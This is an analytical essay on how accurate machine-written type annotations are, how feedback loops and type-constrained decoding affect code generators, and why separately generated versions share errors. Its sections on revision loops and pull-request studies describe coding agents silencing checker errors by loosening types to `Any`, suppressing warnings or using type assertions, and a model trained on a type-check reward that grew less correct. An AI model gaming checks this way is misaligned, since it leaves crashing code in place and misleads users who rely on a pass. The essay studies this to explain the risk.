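The candidates saw only plain text, but a code editor would have shown them most of the answers. People who read generated code in a chat window often lack that help too.

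### Are declarations clutter?

Declarations may seem to be clutter if the checker can infer every type. Damas and Milner note that ML programmers need not mention types because the compiler assigns them. After several years of research and teaching with the language, they still counted compile-time error detection among its strongest points. A developer in the study by Schiller and colleagues objected similarly to contracts on private methods, which his team thought added too little to justify the "code bloat" and the slower program. The objection is strongest for types that a generator adds after reading the code, since they give people more to read and mostly repeat what inference would find.

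One argument for declaring types is that they document the code. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger list readability and better code completion among the benefits of annotations. An editor can display inferred types too, but a declared type stays the same when the body changes. If an agent edits `apply` so that it calls `f` twice, an inferred signature changes with the body, but the type checker reports an error if the signature was declared.

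Declarations also help to locate errors. Without one, the faulty version of `apply` passes the checker on its own. The error appears only when another line calls it with, say, a function from strings to integers. The checker then reports an error at that line, although the call is correct and the mistake is in the definition, which in a large program may be in a different file. With a declaration, the checker reports the error inside `apply`.

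A declared type helps only if it is right and people trust it. In one of the debugging tasks that Bañados Schwerter and colleagues set, a function called `thrice` was correct and matched its annotations, which required a callback from strings to strings. Another part of the program passed it a function that squared numbers, and `any` hid the mismatch from the checker. Of the participants who worked without the debugging tool, 80% proposed changing `thrice` to suit the faulty code, even though its declaration was correct. A wrong declaration from a generator can instead lead people to change correct code to fit it, because the checker assumes the declared type is right and reports the error in the function body.

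## How accurate machine-written type annotations are

If a wrong declaration can lead people to change correct code, it matters how often machines declare the wrong type. Researchers usually measure this by deleting the developers' annotations from a project, having a tool replace them, and comparing the two versions. Scores have risen from about 57% for a 2018 model to about 93% for a 2026 one, although the two tests used different languages and projects.

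### Four ways to score an annotation

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of annotations that are identical to the developer's. Some studies first convert different spellings of a type to a common form, so that `Optional[int]` and `Union[int, None]`, which both mean "an integer or None", count as the same.

An annotation can fail exact match and still be correct. `remove_duplicates` declares its parameter as `list[int]`. Both versions of the function only read the parameter, so `Sequence[int]`, which covers lists, tuples and other ordered collections, would also be correct.

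Outer-type match compares only the outermost part of a type, so `list[str]` counts as a match for `list[int]`, even though the difference matters when code adds up the elements.

TypeSim, which Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TYPYBENCH*, introduced, grades similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. For two simple types *t* and *t′*, let *A*(*t*) be the set of operations that *t* supports, leaving out those that every Python object has. The similarity is the number of shared operations divided by the number that either type supports:

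$$s(t, t') = \frac{|A(t) \cap A(t')|}{|A(t) \cup A(t')|}.$$

For types that contain other types, TypeSim averages the similarity of the outer types and the similarity of the inner types. For example, `list[int]` and `Sequence[float]` score (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65, because a list shares 0.7 of its operations with a sequence and an integer shares 0.6 with a floating-point number. For unions, such as "integer or string", TypeSim pairs up the members to maximize their total similarity, then divides that total by the size of the larger union.

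| Developer's type | Machine's type | Exact match | Outer-type match | TypeSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list[int]` | `Sequence[float]` | No | No | 0.65 |
| `list[int]` | `Sequence[int]` | No | No | 0.85 |
| `list[int]` | `list[str]` | No | Yes | 0.53 |
| `dict[Union[int, str], str]` | `dict[str, str]` | No | Yes | 0.875 |

TypeSim can rate a harmful mistake above a harmless difference. `Sequence[int]`, which would be a good annotation for `remove_duplicates`, scores 0.85. `dict[str, str]`, the wrong type that hid the crash in `check_dict_case`, scores 0.875 because its only error is leaving out integer keys.

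The fourth measure counts the errors that a type checker reports once the machine's types are in place. It doesn't use the developer's types, so it works even on projects that nobody has annotated. However, a tool can get a low count by writing `Any` or by leaving types out. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the small model Llama 3 8B caused an average of 187.5 errors per project, about half of GPT-4o's 366.0, but it had failed to supply 51% of the types.

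Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger object that counting errors assumes the underlying code is correct. If the code has a bug, the right annotation may add an error that a wrong one would remove. Their example is QuAC, a tool that infers types from the operations in the code. It annotated both parameters of `add(a, b)` as `SupportsAdd`, meaning any value that supports addition. mypy then accepted the call `add(10, "bar")`, which crashes.

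### The 2023 TypeScript study

Early models learned from public code. DeepTyper, a neural network from 2018, matched 56.9% of the types developers had written in its TypeScript test projects. LambdaNet, from 2020, reached 64.2% on a different set of projects. Yee and Guha (2023) argued in *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* that such figures can mislead, because a single wrong annotation is enough to make a whole package fail the type check. They converted 513 popular JavaScript packages to TypeScript with DeepTyper, LambdaNet and InCoder, a general code model they used only for function parameters.

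| Model | Packages that passed | Files without errors | Match with human-written types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTyper | 20.7% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| LambdaNet | 8.9% | 25.2% | 41.5% |
| InCoder | 19.1% | 69.2% | 27.3% |

LambdaNet's annotations matched human-written types most often but passed the type checker least often. Part of the reason may be that LambdaNet wrote more specific types, which are more likely to cause type errors. In the files without errors, about 25% of its annotations were `any` or something nearly as loose, compared with about 40% of InCoder's and 60% of DeepTyper's.

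Yee and Guha also found wrong types that the compiler accepted. In a package for reading and writing floating-point numbers, DeepTyper declared a true-or-false parameter as a number, and nothing in the function's body conflicted with that. In another case, LambdaNet declared a parameter as a string when it should have been a function. The body checks at runtime that the argument is a function and throws an exception if it isn't, so every call that followed the annotation would fail.

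In the same study, DeepTyper and InCoder wrote `Buffer` where the developer had written `Uint8Array`. Yee and Guha count this mismatch as valid because `Buffer` is a subtype of `Uint8Array`.

### Passing mypy on 6,000 Python snippets

Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models*, measured both passes and matches on 6,000 pieces of open-source Python code. They gave a model the code and its syntax tree, and asked it to add types without changing anything else. If mypy reported errors, the model received them and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

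| Model | Snippets that passed mypy | Exact match | Outer-type match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% | 65.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 88.6% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| o3-mini | about 88.6% | 70.2% | 79.1% |
| o4-mini | about 88.6% | 68.2% | 76.0% |

One passage in the paper gives GPT-4o-mini's exact-match rate as 67.2% instead. Type4Py, an older model trained specifically to predict Python types, had an exact-match rate of 75.8% on the full dataset the snippets came from.

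The pass rate counts whole snippets, while the exact-match rate counts individual annotations. Some mismatches will be harmless, like `Sequence[int]` for `list[int]`. Many of the failures had nothing to do with the types; mypy was reporting missing return statements and undefined names that were already in the code.

Wrong types could also pass the check easily. The snippets came without the rest of their projects, so there was often no calling code to conflict with a wrong parameter type. Bharti and colleagues told mypy to ignore imports it could not find, and mypy treats anything from such an import as `Any`. The models also sometimes used very broad types. One annotated function, which extracts security settings, has a parameter of type `Any` and a return type of `Dict[Any, Any]`, a dictionary whose keys and values can be of any type.

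As a rough estimate for GPT-4.1-mini, learning that a snippet passed raises the chance that one of its annotations matches the developer's from 70.5% to at most about 80%. This assumes that passing and failing snippets contain equally many annotations on average, so that 88.6% of all annotations are in snippets that passed. Even if every matching annotation is in one of those snippets, only 70.5 / 88.6, or about 80%, of the annotations there match. The limit would be higher if failing snippets had more annotations than passing ones, which is plausible because the models struggled with code longer than 150 lines.

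### Types that have to agree across files

A function in one file can get its arguments from other files, so a type that looks right locally can be wrong for the project. *TYPYBENCH* tests this with 50 Python repositories. Dong and colleagues gave the models one file at a time and ran mypy on the combined result. GPT-4o had the highest TypeSim score, 0.804, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 0.788. But GPT-4o's types caused an average of 366.0 errors per repository, compared with 127.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

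The developers' own annotations caused 141.8 errors on average, so the answers in such benchmarks aren't perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's annotations caused fewer errors on average, although a few repositories with hundreds of errors strongly affect the averages. It did worse than the developers on 29 of the repositories.

Nested types, such as a dictionary of lists of tuples, were harder to match exactly. GPT-4o matched 79% of the simplest types but only 35% of those with five levels of nesting. Its TypeSim score fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, so most of its answers for the complex types were partly right.

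Dong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o an entire repository at once for three small projects. The number of errors fell from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4 and from 6 to 0. The TypeSim score rose for one project but dropped from 0.86 to 0.60 and from 0.92 to 0.70 for the other two. They attribute this to the model's difficulty in finding what it needed in such a long input and writing out all the types in the required format.

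*Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PyTIR, a tool for making types agree across files. PyTIR builds a graph of the dependencies between functions, classes and variables. A language model annotates the items whose dependencies already have types, and PyTIR includes the new types as context when the model annotates the next items. mypy checks each new annotation against the rest of the project. If they conflict, PyTIR withdraws a type and asks the model again. If the conflict persists, PyTIR falls back to `Any`.

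They tested PyTIR with the model DeepSeek-V3 on 12 repositories, and switched off parts of it to see what each contributed.

| Version | Exact match | TypeSim | New mypy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.72 | 0.81 | 4,186 |
| With the dependency graph | 0.81 | 0.88 | 3,478 |
| With mypy feedback | 0.81 | 0.87 | 659 |
| With both | 0.84 | 0.89 | 554 |

PyTIR had the same exact-match score with only the graph as with only the feedback, but the number of errors differed by a factor of five. Equally accurate sets of types can cause very different numbers of errors, because a wrong type on a function with 50 callers can produce 50 errors, while one on a function that nobody calls may produce none. The `Any` fallback also removes errors without adding matches. Once a tool has revised its types to satisfy mypy, a low error count is weaker evidence that the types are right.

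Almost all of the 554 remaining errors were in categories that PyTIR ignores while it works because they mostly come from missing annotations. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reduced the errors to 335 but left the exact-match score about the same, at 0.83.

*Typify* (2026), which presents a tool that infers types for a whole project without a language model, notes that annotations from language models can also vary from one run to the next. Two files annotated on different days might then disagree even if each is reasonable by itself.

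### Scores with 2026 models

The newest scores come from *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026). They compared Aider, an open-source coding assistant, with their own tool, SALT, on 12 of the *TYPYBENCH* projects. SALT first infers as many types as it can by analysing the code, then uses the language model only for the rest. The percentages are exact matches after the types are converted to a common spelling.

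| Model | Aider | SALT | Where annotations were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 72.0% | 76.8% | Every file |
| gpt-oss | 82.4% | 84.1% | Every file |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1% | 85.8% | Every file |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 93.1% | A 10% sample of files |

GPT-5.5 had an easier test than the other models. To save money, Oh and colleagues removed annotations from only a tenth of the files, so the model could look up the developers' types in the rest of the project. When used with Aider, it still differed from the developers on about 117 of 1,606 annotations.

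All 12 projects are also popular and date from before 2024, so the models may have seen the annotated originals in training. Dong and colleagues found some sign of this in older models, which averaged a TypeSim score of 0.705 on repositories created before 2024 and 0.649 on newer ones.

SALT looks for evidence about a function in both its body and its callers. In one example, a caller passes "utf-8" as the `encoding` parameter, which suggests a string. The body also has a branch for `bytes`, Python's type for raw binary data, so SALT declares `str | bytes`. Looking at callers could also help with `check_dict_case` if some line of the program passed it a dictionary with an integer key.

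Even a perfect score on such a benchmark would not bring *s*, the share of catchable errors that the declared types miss, to zero. The code in these projects is mature and mostly right, so a model can infer the right types from it. A model that is very good at this will also infer wrong types from wrong code, as with `check_dict_case`. Sun and colleagues similarly acknowledge that type errors in the source code can cause PyTIR to produce wrong annotations. To estimate *s*, researchers would have to give models wrong code along with the original request and count how often the models declared a type that excluded the error, which none of these studies did.

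### Types taken from program runs

RightTyper, the tool by Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, runs the program, records the types of the values that go into and come out of each function, and turns these records into annotations. To save time, it records only the first five calls of each function and any later calls that fall within short, randomly timed windows. Recording this way slowed programs down by about 27%.

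TypeEvalPy is a set of 153 short programs with an answer for each type. It has 850 answers and scores tools by exact match, according to *PastaLean* (2026), a paper on translating Python into the proof language Lean. To test RightTyper on it, Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger added calls so that the code would run, cut the list to 827 types that Python allows people to annotate, and scored the results with their own version of TypeSim. RightTyper got 99.8% and GPT-4o got 95%.

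While doing this, they found errors in the benchmark's answers and sent corrections to its authors, who accepted them. A tool that had given the right type in those cases would have lost points. RightTyper lost points for a correct answer because TypeSim gives a low score to general types such as `Iterator` when the expected answer is more specific.

Real code was harder to annotate. On five widely used packages with 10,964 annotations, RightTyper scored 77.2% and GPT-4o 72.6%. RightTyper can't record types in branches that never run, and developers often declare a broader type than the runs use. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the comparison may differ with a current one. It also worked without docstrings, the descriptions that developers write inside functions, because the researchers removed them to be fair to tools that can't process English. This took away much of the text explaining what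 a function was supposed to do.

Types recorded while a program runs come from the data it handles, so a model's misreading of the request doesn't directly affect them. Suppose a generator declares string keys for `check_dict_case`, but the program runs on a customer's file that contains an integer key. A tool that records arguments can pick up the integer, and the recorded type will contradict the declared one. That information comes from the customer's file, so if the only runs are tests that the generator wrote, and it assumed string keys there too, the recorded type will again be `dict[str, str]`.

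Recorded return types have the same weakness as the contracts Daikon inferred. If `remove_duplicates` returns a set by mistake, RightTyper will annotate it as returning a set. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger warn that tests that exercise unintended behavior can produce annotations that reflect it.

Recorded types are therefore more useful for comparison with declared types than as a replacement for them. If the author declared a list but the recorded type is a set, the function is worth checking. RightTyper keeps existing annotations by default, so making this comparison requires either running it on a copy of the code without them or setting it to overwrite them and reviewing the changes.

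## When the generator revises code and types until the checker accepts

PyTIR and the mypy experiment by Bharti and colleagues both showed a model its type errors and asked it to try again. Coding agents do the same with whole programs. An agent writes code, runs the checker and revises in response to the errors, repeating this until the checker reports none or the agent reaches a limit. Bharti and colleagues told their models to change only the types, but a coding agent can usually change the code too, so it has several ways to make an error disappear.

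### Three ways to remove one error

Suppose an agent writes `check_dict_case`, but this time correctly declares that the keys can be strings or integers:

```python
def check_dict_case(d: dict[str | int, str]) -> bool:
    if not d:
        return False
    return all(k.islower() for k in d) or all(k.isupper() for k in d)
```

mypy reports that integers have no `islower` method. Each of these changes removes the error:

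```python
# Correct the body
    return (all(isinstance(k, str) and k.islower() for k in d)
            or all(isinstance(k, str) and k.isupper() for k in d))

# Declare string keys only
def check_dict_case(d: dict[str, str]) -> bool:

# Loosen the type
def check_dict_case(d: dict[Any, str]) -> bool:
```

| Change | What the function does at an integer key | What mypy reports if a call passes an integer key |
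|---|---|---|
| Correct the body | Returns False | Nothing |
| Declare string keys only | Crashes | An error at the call |
| Loosen the type | Crashes | Nothing |

For this request, correcting the body is the right change. If the user's dictionaries had only string keys, the right change would be to declare string keys instead. The choice depends on the request, which mypy doesn't receive, so it accepts all three versions of the function.

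Using `Any` is the most harmful choice here, because the function still crashes and mypy no longer warns about calls that would make it crash. An agent can do much the same with a comment that makes the checker ignore a line, or in TypeScript with a type assertion, which makes the compiler treat a value as whatever type the author names.

### What a pass shows after revision

Revision also changes what a pass says about a program. In the invented example with 100 right and 100 wrong programs, types from a careful person let the checker catch 27 of the wrong ones. Discarding those 27 leaves a batch that is 58% right. If an agent instead revises them until they pass, the user receives all 200. Let *r* be the share of the 27 that revision makes right. Then

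$$\text{share of delivered programs that are right} = \frac{100 + 27r}{200}.$$

After revision, 63.5% of the accepted programs are right if the agent repairs every rejected program properly, and 50% are right if it only loosens types. Among the programs that passed the first time, 58% are right. Revising the rejected programs therefore gives a better batch than discarding them if *r*, the share of revised programs that are right, is above 58%.

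Every delivered program passes the checker, so a pass no longer helps to separate right programs from wrong ones, whatever the value of *r*. The result of the first check would still help, as would a list of the types the agent changed, but a user who sees only the final report has neither. The same reasoning applies when an agent revises a program and a formal specification until a verifier accepts them.

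Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, ran such loops with seven recent models. In one task, the models translated C libraries into Rust by filling in a skeleton of data structures and function signatures, which they had to keep. In the ordinary loop, the compiler checked each complete version and the model received the errors, for up to 20 rounds. The researchers also tried a loop that reports errors while the model is still writing. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures:

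| Compiler feedback | Compiled | Passed the tests | Compiled but failed the tests | Share of compiling programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 32.0% | 16.2% | 66% |
| After each complete version | 92.5% | 61.0% | 31.5% | 66% |
| During writing as well | 97.4% | 62.3% | 35.1% | 64% |

The loop was clearly worth running, since it almost doubled the share of programs that passed the tests. But it also almost doubled the share that compiled and failed them. Without feedback, 32% of all programs passed the tests, compared with 66% of those that compiled. With feedback after each version, the figures were 61% and 66%, so compiling was weaker evidence that a program would pass. In a second task, which involved recently changed library functions, every program that Opus 4.8 wrote with feedback during writing compiled and 86.7% passed the tests, so compiling did not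 help predict which ones would pass.

Weaker models seem to make worse repairs. When Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, received feedback after each version, the share of its translations that compiled rose from 14.5% to 64.0%, but the share of compiling programs that passed the tests fell from 57% to 47%.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models 699 programming tasks in C and returned compiler errors to them for up to five rounds. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B ended with only one program that did not compile. For most models, the programs' similarity to reference solutions hardly changed, though similarity is a poor measure of correctness. The researchers also judged the programs for three tasks by hand. Among these 48 programs, one per model for each task, the number of incorrect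 programs fell from 26 to 14, while partly correct ones rose from 10 to 18 and correct ones only from 12 to 16. Programs that did not compile counted as incorrect, so some of the drop in incorrect programs came simply from getting more of them to compile.

The loop can do much more when compile errors are the main obstacle. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rarely used language with dependent types. GPT-5 solved 22 on its first attempt and 54 after up to 20 rounds of compiler errors and failed tests. On difficult exercises, most rounds went into getting the program to compile, after which it needed few changes to pass the tests. The tests came from Exercism, the website that publishes the exercises, so they are better evidence of correctness than compilation is. But the loop also used them, and a model that can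 keep revising until the tests pass may produce code that handles only the tested cases.

### Blocking type errors as the model writes

Type-constrained decoding is an extreme form of this loop that prevents type errors from entering the program at all. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check at this point. If no well-typed program could begin with the code so far plus the new token, the system sets the token's probability to zero and picks again.

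In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num` in TypeScript. `parseInt` needs a string, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama 34B would have continued with `, 10)`, which is a type error. The system searches for operations that turn a number into a string and finds `.toString()`, so it blocks the comma and allows the dot. The model then writes `num.toString()`, which is correct.

Any program the system finishes should be well typed, whether or not it does what the user asked, so type-checking the finished program would provide no further evidence that it does.

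Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short tasks. The tasks supplied the function signatures. When the models wrote or translated functions, the constraint reduced compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Some errors remained because the models repeated themselves until they ran out of time.

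Correctness improved much less. The constraint raised the share of programs that passed the tests by an average of 3.5% in relative terms when the models wrote functions and 5.0% when they translated them. On HumanEval, for example, the number of Qwen2.5 32B's 636 programs that failed to compile fell from 17 to 2, and the share that passed the tests rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Because so few had failed to compile, fixing all of them could not have helped much. The relative gain was larger, at 37%, when the models had to repair programs that did not compile.

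Blocking a type error doesn't guarantee correct code. In another example, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor but left out the return value for when its loop found none. The constraint forced the model to add a statement, and it added `return 1`. That was correct, but `return 0` would also have satisfied the type.

The design of the comparison also favored the constraint. The system supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the ones that failed to compile. This meant the constraint could not make an already correct program worse.

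Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same system and models but applied the constraint to every program from the start. Correctness was then higher without the constraint in nearly every setting, and in the two exceptions the difference was not statistically significant. These are some of the HumanEval results with the least random sampling:

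| Model | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint | Compiled without constraint | Compiled with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

The main reason is that the system also blocks valid code. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the system would have rejected 982 of them. For instance, it doesn't allow a program to call a function defined later in the file. In one task, a model tried to call `isPalindrome`, which it was going to define further down. The system blocked the name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". Like `isPalindrome`, `isNaN` takes a number and returns a boolean, so the program was well typed but gave wrong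 answers.

Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models with a reward that depended only on whether a program passed the system's type check. After this training, 97.9% of the HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint compiled, up from 91.8%, but 32.8% were correct, down from 35.7%. They attribute the drop in correctness to the reward favoring well-typed but wrong programs. Qwen2.5 32B's correctness without the constraint hardly changed.

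A constraint that accepts all valid code may still be useful. For TOML, a simple configuration file format, a complete syntax check raised the share of files that Gemma 2 2B got exactly right from 31.3% to 48.1%. But it made no difference for a newer Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, which rarely made syntax errors.

### When the errors arrive

Constrained decoding needs access to a model's token probabilities, which the companies behind the leading models generally don't provide. The faster loop that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested doesn't need them. It completes the unfinished program with placeholders and runs the ordinary Rust compiler on it. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the model receives the message and starts again. In an analysis of 961 faulty files, this method typically reported the first error 3 lines after it occurred, compared with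 89 lines when the compiler ran only on the whole file. Its error reports also averaged 5.5 messages instead of 13.8.

*In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025), a programmer's account of using coding agents, describes late type errors as one of the problems. The agents wrote types but largely ignored them when there was no type check in the loop, and in Ronacher's tests they did worse when there was one. An agent would get its code to run, discover the type errors much later, and use up a lot of its context (the limited amount of text a model can work with) fixing them. Running the check after every edit used even more context.

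Ronacher found that complicated types made this worse. When agents ran into errors involving the types of TanStack Router, a TypeScript library, they tried "all kinds of manipulations", none of which helped. Go, whose types are simpler and strictly enforced, worked much better.

Ronacher's impressions date from August 2025 and come without published measurements, and both models and agents have improved a lot since. In the 2026 Rust experiments, compiler feedback raised the share of programs that passed the tests, for all seven models and on both tasks. His description of unhelpful changes to complicated types is still a reason to check how an agent removed an error.

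### How often agents add `any`

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) looked for loosened types in pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. They started with 33,596 TypeScript pull requests by AI agents and 5,080 by people. A search for type-related words and syntax reduced these to 1,083 by agents and 655 by people. One GPT-4o agent then checked whether each pull request involved types, and a second reviewed its decision, which left 545 by agents and 269 by people. On 50 pull requests two researchers had labeled by hand, the search found 85% of the relevant ones, and the GPT-4o stage made no mistakes.

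The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for people's. Although the agents' average is nine times higher, the effect size is small, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.32. This implies a standard deviation of about 6, several times the agents' average, so a minority of pull requests with many additions probably accounts for much of the difference. Among the agents, Cursor added `any` about 2.5 times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it.

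The difference was much larger for advanced type features. Agents averaged 5.5 to 6.7 different features per pull request, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for people (*d* = 1.45). Some of these features make code safer, but others, such as type assertions, bypass the checker.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. Their data fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the study counted what was in the pull requests and did not observe whether an agent added `any` in response to an error. The agents and people may also have worked on different tasks. For example, an agent that converts a JavaScript file to TypeScript has far more chances to use `any` than a person who fixes one function. The averages are per pull request, so differences in pull request size could also contribute.

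The surrounding tool also affects how often a model writes `any`. In the annotation tests by Oh and colleagues, Aider produced 82.3% more annotations consisting only of `Any` than SALT did with the same three models, although the type checker reported similar numbers of errors for both.

Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of people's. Lee and colleagues suggest that type problems may therefore be getting into projects unnoticed, but they warn that the tasks may differ and that a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers overlooked anything. The acceptance rates are also hard to compare because many more of people's pull requests were still undecided. Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of people's, which left about 12% of the agents' and 72% of people's neither accepted nor rejected. Among those with a decision, maintainers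 accepted 52% of the agents' pull requests and 91% of people's.

### Changing types while keeping behavior fixed

An agent that can change both code and types may also break working code to satisfy the checker. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) presents a tool that prevents this when agents add types to old JavaScript projects. The agents write types in comments, which have no effect when the program runs. After each edit, the tool compiles the file to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the original. If the two differ, it alerts the agent that the edit has changed what the program does.

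When an agent can't fix an error without changing what the code does, it adds a comment that suppresses the error. If the error seems to be a real bug, the agent marks the line for a person to review. Otherwise it explains why the code is valid.

Pohle tested the tool with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two company projects with 81,000 lines of code and 633 type errors. It cleared all the errors in 20 minutes for $25, often by suppressing them. The job had previously taken an experienced developer a full working day. The agents added 409 suppressions, of which Pohle counts 383 as necessary and 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent had suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of at its single source.

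Comparing the compiled output catches changes to the program's behavior, but not wrong annotations or uses of `any`, which compile to the same JavaScript as correct annotations. Pohle has so far built only the first of three planned phases and leaves the correctness of the annotations to future work.

The comparison also preserves existing bugs. In a JavaScript version of `check_dict_case`, it would let an agent declare string keys only or loosen the type, but it would flag the corrected body because the correction changes what the program does. Under this rule, the agent could at best keep the right type, suppress the error and mark the bug for a person. The rule makes sense for software that a company has relied on for years, where an unexpected change could do serious harm. There is much less reason to preserve the behavior of code that a generator wrote a minute ago and nobody has relied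 on yet.

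## Why separately generated versions share errors

When the same AI writes both the code and the types, it can misread the request the same way in both, and revising them until the checker accepts them does not correct the mistake. To reduce such errors, the user could start a new conversation and ask for a postcondition without showing the code, or ask another company's model for one. Engineers have studied a similar idea since the 1970s, mainly for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Their experience suggests that separate work prevents some shared errors but leaves many in place.

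### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All N programs then run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978.

Two versions can't produce a majority, but a disagreement between them can still trigger a safe response. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. A type checker likewise reports a mismatch without establishing whether the code or the type is wrong.

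The method remained rare because N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create and that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same specification.

The case for N-version programming assumes that versions fail independently, so their failure probabilities can be multiplied. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000, both should fail on only one input in a million. But programmers who have never met can still find the same inputs difficult, and then both versions fail together more often than that.

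### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how wrong it can be to assume that separately written versions fail independently. Of all the people who might write the program, θ(*x*) is the share whose version would fail on input *x*. An easy input has a θ close to 0, and an input that half of all programmers get wrong has a θ of 0.5. For an AI model, the population is all the programs it might write in response to one prompt.

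Now pick two versions at random. For a fixed input *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and picking one has no effect on the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The overall probability is the average of this over the inputs that occur in use. Writing E for that average,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The last step follows from the definition of variance, $E[\theta^2] - (E[\theta])^2$. A single version fails with probability $E[\theta]$, so two independent versions would both fail with probability $(E[\theta])^2$. The variance of $\theta$ is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds this. It is zero only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input, so versions fail independently only if the inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

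Suppose θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Then

$$E[\theta] = 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01, \qquad E[\theta^2] = 0.02 \times 0.5^2 = 0.005.$$

If two versions each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. But if they fail only on the same hard inputs, and each has a 50% chance of failing on those, then whenever one version fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing too. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, fifty times higher, even though neither was copied from the other.

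Voting doesn't help in this example. The majority of three versions fails on an input with probability θ²(3 − 2θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0.5. A vote of three therefore fails on 1% of inputs, the same as a single version. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, a vote of three would fail on 65% of them and a vote of five on 68%, so adding versions would make the system worse.

Voting helps when θ is below 0.5, though less than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than a tenth of the programmers' versions to fail, and the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because θ varies between inputs, it takes seventeen.

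### Versions made by different methods

A second run of the same model draws another program from the same population, so the Eckhardt–Lee formula applies to it directly. A different model may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions made by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities for methods A and B, then

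$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose each method has a θ of 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, as before. The result depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

| Hard inputs of A and B | Covariance | Both versions fail |
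|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.0049 | 0.5% of inputs |
| Half of them shared | 0.0024 | 0.25% of inputs |
| None shared | −0.0001 | Never |

The worst case is when the same inputs are hard for both versions, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes. If the versions share no hard inputs, they fail together less often than independent versions, which would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, and Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a real example. Two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor had faults in similar functions. One fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two functions were never wrong at the same time.

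Whether a second AI model is worth asking therefore depends on how often the same inputs are hard for both models, which only experiments can determine.

### A type and a program as two readings of one request

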